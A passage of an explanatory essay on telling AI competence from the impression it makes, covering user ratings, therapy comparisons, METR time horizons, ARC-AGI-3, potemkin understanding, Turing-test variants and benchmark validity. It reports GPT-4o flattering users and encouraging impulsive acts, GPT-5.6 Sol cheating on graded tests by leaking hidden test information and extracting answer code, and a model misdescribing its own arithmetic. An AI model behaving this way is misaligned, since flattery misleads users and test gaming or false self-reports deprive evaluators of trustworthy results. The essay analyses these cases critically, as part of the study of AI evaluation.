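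A clearer example comes from ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-4o, and three days later began to withdraw the update because the model had started flattering users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

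OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery, and that users' feedback had probably made the problem worse. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

Ratings also failed to reveal the problem before the launch. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

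The testers also had only their impressions, but these were more accurate than the ratings because the testers had long experience of how the model was supposed to behave and were looking for faults. A user who has just read a compliment may press the thumbs-up button without asking whether it was deserved. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

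### ChatGPT and the therapists

In psychotherapy, the setting Weizenbaum chose for ELIZA, how much people like a reply is an especially poor guide to its value. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared replies by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, with replies by 13 professionals, most of them psychologists, but did not test ELIZA itself.

The researchers wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy. The professionals, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT, wrote replies and voted for the best ones. The researchers picked the best of ChatGPT's replies. For each scene, 830 members of the American public then read either the professionals' reply or ChatGPT's, chosen at random, and guessed who had written it.

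Participants could hardly tell the therapists' replies from ChatGPT's. They correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, where guessing would give 50%. Recognition of the therapist's reply varied widely between scenes, from 33% to 78%.

Participants also rated each reply on five statements, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total score of 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' 26.1. The difference is only 1.6 points on a 30-point range, though Hatch and colleagues describe it as large. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long, and it had instructions to aim for the qualities that participants would rate.

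Who participants thought had written the reply went with a much bigger difference:

| Actual author | Rating when participants credited a therapist | Rating when participants credited ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Participants guessed who wrote each reply, so they may have marked a reply down because they thought a machine wrote it, or guessed ChatGPT because they found the reply cold. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to label replies at random and see whether the ratings changed.

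Neither the guesses nor the ratings measure the quality of treatment. The participants were not the people in the scenes, and fewer than a fifth had ever been to couple therapy. They read single replies, whereas a therapist has to remember what a couple said last month and notice when an approach isn't working. Above all, the replies could not improve or harm anyone's relationship. Even the ratings of whether the therapist "understands the speaker" measured how understanding the reply seemed to a bystander, and ELIZA was good at giving a similar impression.

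Researchers have to follow patients over time to find out whether a chatbot helps. *The algorithmic patient* cites growing evidence that automated systems can produce real improvements in depression and anxiety. It also warns of a "Turing Trap", in which people judge AI therapy by whether it can imitate the results of human therapy, including symptom relief. That warning goes too far if it treats recovery as one more form of imitation, because a patient who is less depressed has benefited whether or not the program resembles a therapist.

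### What ratings are good for

Users can rate replies to requests that have no single right answer, which an answer key can't cover. Arena receives many such requests. Chiang and colleagues sorted its users' requests into about 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest accounted for only 1% of the total. Users also keep asking new questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. However, Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of one large sample of requests were duplicates or near-duplicates.

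Some requests do reveal competence. In a small comparison by Chiang and colleagues, with an AI as the judge, GPT-4 beat an older Llama model on 97% of requests to program a game but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations. A leaderboard that separates difficult requests from easy ones can therefore measure competence better than an overall score can. Even Singh and colleagues say that large-scale evaluation by users, "done right", provides a valuable signal.

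For some qualities, an evaluator should measure people's impressions. A letter of condolence is cold if nearly everyone who reads it finds it cold. The same goes for whether a joke is funny or an explanation is clear to the person who asked for it. But many requests also involve matters of fact. A patient who asks a chatbot how to take a new medicine is the best judge of whether the instructions are easy to follow, yet may not know whether the dose is right.

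## What kinds of test can tell competence from impression?

A test can distinguish competence from impression if something other than a judge's opinion determines whether an answer is right. A pharmacist can check the dose in a chatbot's instructions, however kind or confident they sound. Such checks work very well for some tasks, though models can cheat on them and a good score may not predict performance on other tasks. Researchers have also tried to improve conversational tests, but so far the changes have mainly helped judges spot machines.

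### Proofs and programs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, however confidently it is written. The models also could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had found it before.

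Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, so a person has to. A single proof also doesn't show how often the models fail. To measure that, evaluators need many tasks of varying difficulty.

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI models, uses mostly software tasks and measures their difficulty by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human experts' time, that it should complete half the time. In a simple version of the calculation, the probability that a model completes a task of t hours is

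P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 20 hours and b is 1, the model should complete half of all 20-hour tasks and 80% of five-hour tasks.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A pleasant manner can't explain such results, because it can't make a faulty program work.

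However, a model can also pass an automatically marked test by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. Evaluators therefore have to inspect how a model reached its result, at least when the result is suspiciously good.

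The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time was much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

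The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

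The main question is whether success on checkable tasks extends to work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, though newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. It also reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks.

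In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) found a much larger gap between horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores and figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on his method of extrapolation, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

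METR had no answer key for the evaluations that models designed, so it had to rely on its staff's opinions. The staff are experts and probably much harder to impress than the average chatbot user, but their opinions are still impressions, and there may be no better way to judge work of this kind.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what their moves do and what the goal is. Since they don't have to say anything, a model can't do well by sounding human or clever. ARC Prize, the organization that made the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. Frontier models scored under 1% when the test launched in March 2026.

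By the autumn, they did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

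The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every move, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company turned on the same two features. OpenAI was puzzled by the low score partly because the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

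A change of setup can therefore change a score as much as a persona prompt can, without any change to the model. But memory helps a model learn a game, whereas slang only helps it seem human. A chess player who forgot every calculation after each move would also play worse. It makes sense to treat the two scores as measuring two different systems, a model with notes and a model with a fuller memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9%.

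Even a perfect score shows only a narrow kind of competence. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and says that GPT-6 Astra's results don't prove that it has general intelligence. The games also don't test whether a model understands what people tell it, because they involve no communication with people.

### Can a model use what it can define?

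Consistency tests check whether a model's answers contradict each other. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

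Write f* for the correct interpretation of a concept and F for the set of interpretations that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions S a *keystone* if

for every f in F, if f agrees with f* on S, then f = f*

and no smaller part of S would do. A person who answers all the questions in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. The same doesn't follow for a language model, which might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does. It would then have what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

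"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It first asked for a definition, which would be evidence of understanding in a person. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as requested. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the models had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

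This is good evidence that a fluent definition shows little about whether these models could apply a concept, but weaker evidence that they failed in ways no human would. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but didn't test people on the same tasks. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet and couldn't write one. Turing's oral examiner was looking for this kind of "parrot fashion" learning, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also requiring models to classify some examples correctly, but this only modestly improved the models' performance on further examples.

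In a second experiment, each model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified what it had written in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04.

Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes of the seven models when producing and editing examples, although it was among the least consistent. DeepSeek-R1 was very consistent but got 52% of the edits wrong. Because a model's answers can be consistent but wrong, a consistency test can reveal a problem but can't show that a model is competent.

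All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Models from late 2026 have proved open conjectures, which they could hardly do without applying exact definitions correctly throughout a long argument. The old error rates therefore shouldn't be quoted as describing current models. However, a mathematical proof doesn't show how well a model would handle rhymes or psychological biases.

### Stricter Turing tests

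Some researchers would rather improve the Turing test than replace it. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, propose longer conversations, expert judges, and witnesses who can use the internet or carry out real tasks such as building a website. They tested a few simpler changes with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model.

The simple version of their test had two parties and lasted two minutes. In the enhanced version, which had three parties and lasted five minutes, the judge and the human witness first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, and both earned a bonus if the judge was right. The table shows how often judges identified the machine.

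| Prompt | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The enhanced test was much harder for the model to pass, but we can't tell which of the changes was responsible. The percentages also aren't quite comparable, because every witness in the simple test was a machine, so a judge who suspected everybody would have scored 100%.

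Rahimov and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt their conclusion that a demanding Turing test requires real intelligence instead of mere imitation. The persona prompt reduced the judges' accuracy by 24 percentage points in the simple test and by 22 in the enhanced one. The groups were too small for a precise comparison, but nothing suggests that the enhanced test was less sensitive to style. Judges caught more machines in the enhanced test, but the same machine still did much better when instructed to make typing mistakes and use slang.

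More time might help judges identify the machine. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Temtsin, Proudfoot and others with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. Rahimov and colleagues think the judges succeeded because the conversations were long. But Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance against GPT-5 with a persona prompt after fifteen minutes, so the model and its prompt may matter more than the length of the conversation.

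A judge could also ask new questions with known answers and check the replies. But the Turing test rewards a machine for passing as human, which gives a competent machine a reason to get hard questions wrong. An examiner who wants to measure competence should ask which witness gave the better answers, and it then hardly matters which one is human.

### Looking inside the model

ELIZA's lack of understanding is easy to show because anyone can read its rules. Nobody can read a language model in the same way, but researchers can trace parts of the calculation behind an answer. Such tracing is relevant if, as Block holds, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

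In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model they found a pattern of activity corresponding to Texas that contributed to the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state as an intermediate step, at least in part, rather than simply recalling that "Dallas" goes with "Austin". This intervention is stronger evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning would be.

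A model's account of how it reached an answer can be unreliable. In another example, the model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one of which estimated the total while the other worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't describe what the model had done. Rapaport suspects the same of ChatGPT's explanation of its pronouns.

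The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. They chose short prompts, and a long conversation would be much harder to trace. The findings also need interpretation. An intermediate step through Texas is a simple inference that ELIZA can't make, but it won't persuade people who think that understanding requires consciousness.

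### Does a test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. Benchmarks often have names like "reasoning" or "safety", and a high score means little if the tasks don't represent what the name describes. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to (construct validity), and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

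Bean and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Its creators said it was useful for probing informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model has to read it correctly, work out what to calculate and do the arithmetic. A failure at any step could produce a wrong answer, so Bean and colleagues suggest assessing the steps separately, for instance by letting the model submit an expression such as 3 × (12 − 4) for a computer to calculate. A model may also give a right answer because it saw the problem in training. Models have done significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the original problems. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they see less support for treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

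Researchers can also check validity by comparing scores across tests. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with one another. The tests may fail to separate the two abilities, or models that are good at one may usually be good at the other.

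Benchmarks that used the same format, such as multiple choice, ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Tests in which a language model marked free answers formed their own group, regardless of subject. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. BBQ's questions often can't be answered from the text, such as which of two people who go to the gym is strong, so a model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

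Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a test is bad, because words like "bias" cover several different things. But if the format of a test affects its results this much, an evaluation that depends on human judges needs a similar check.

### An experiment with four contestants

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods, to see whether the scores depend on the trait or on the method. Researchers could build on this to test an evaluation of chatbots, by varying competence while keeping style constant and then doing the reverse.

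Suppose they invent a board game and write 500 questions about whether particular moves are legal. Since the game is new, no model can have memorized the answers. Four contestants answer the questions:

- ELIZA, as a control
- a weaker language model, in a plain style
- a stronger language model, in the same plain style
- the stronger model again, with its answers reworded in a warm, confident style

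The researchers check that the rewording hasn't changed any of the verdicts. Rewording is safer than using a persona prompt, since a model told to play someone bad at maths may really do worse. Judges then see one answer at a time and say whether it is correct. Half the judges, chosen at random, have an answer key. The results in the table are invented.

| Contestant | Correct answers | Accepted by judges without the key | Accepted by judges with the key |
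|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Weaker model, plain | 60% | 70% | 61% |
| Stronger model, plain | 90% | 76% | 89% |
| Stronger model, warm | 90% | 91% | 90% |

An evaluation tracks competence if the stronger model beats the weaker one by about the true difference between them, changing the style barely affects the scores, and ELIZA scores close to zero. The judges with the key show this pattern. They accept the stronger model's plain answers 28 points more often than the weaker model's, close to the true difference of 30, and the warm style adds only one point.

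Without the key, the same difference in competence adds six points and the warm style adds 15. These judges respond mostly to the impression the answers make, even though they reject ELIZA almost every time. Only the weaker model tests whether they notice mistakes in a fluent answer. The three-party Turing test fails the same check, because a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate while GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

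Other results from judges who have the key would point to faults in the experiment. If ELIZA scored well, the judges would be giving credit for evasive replies. If style still affected the scores, the key would probably leave too much room for interpretation. If the two models scored the same, the questions would be too easy or too hard to separate them.

Errors can also cancel out in the totals. Judges who wrongly accepted 50 answers and wrongly rejected 50 others would have a perfect total, so the researchers should count the two kinds of mistake separately. They would also need many verdicts, because even with 500 for each contestant, the margin of error on a difference like the six points above is about five or six points. It could be larger if each judge marked many answers.

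The experiment tests how far to trust judges when there is no answer key. If a key exists, a computer could do the marking without judges. If judges without the key had done nearly as well as those with it, that would be a reason to rely on them for similar questions that nobody has answered yet, but a poor reason to rely on them for very different ones. To learn whether patients can judge a chatbot's medical advice, researchers should use patients as the judges and medical questions that doctors can already answer.
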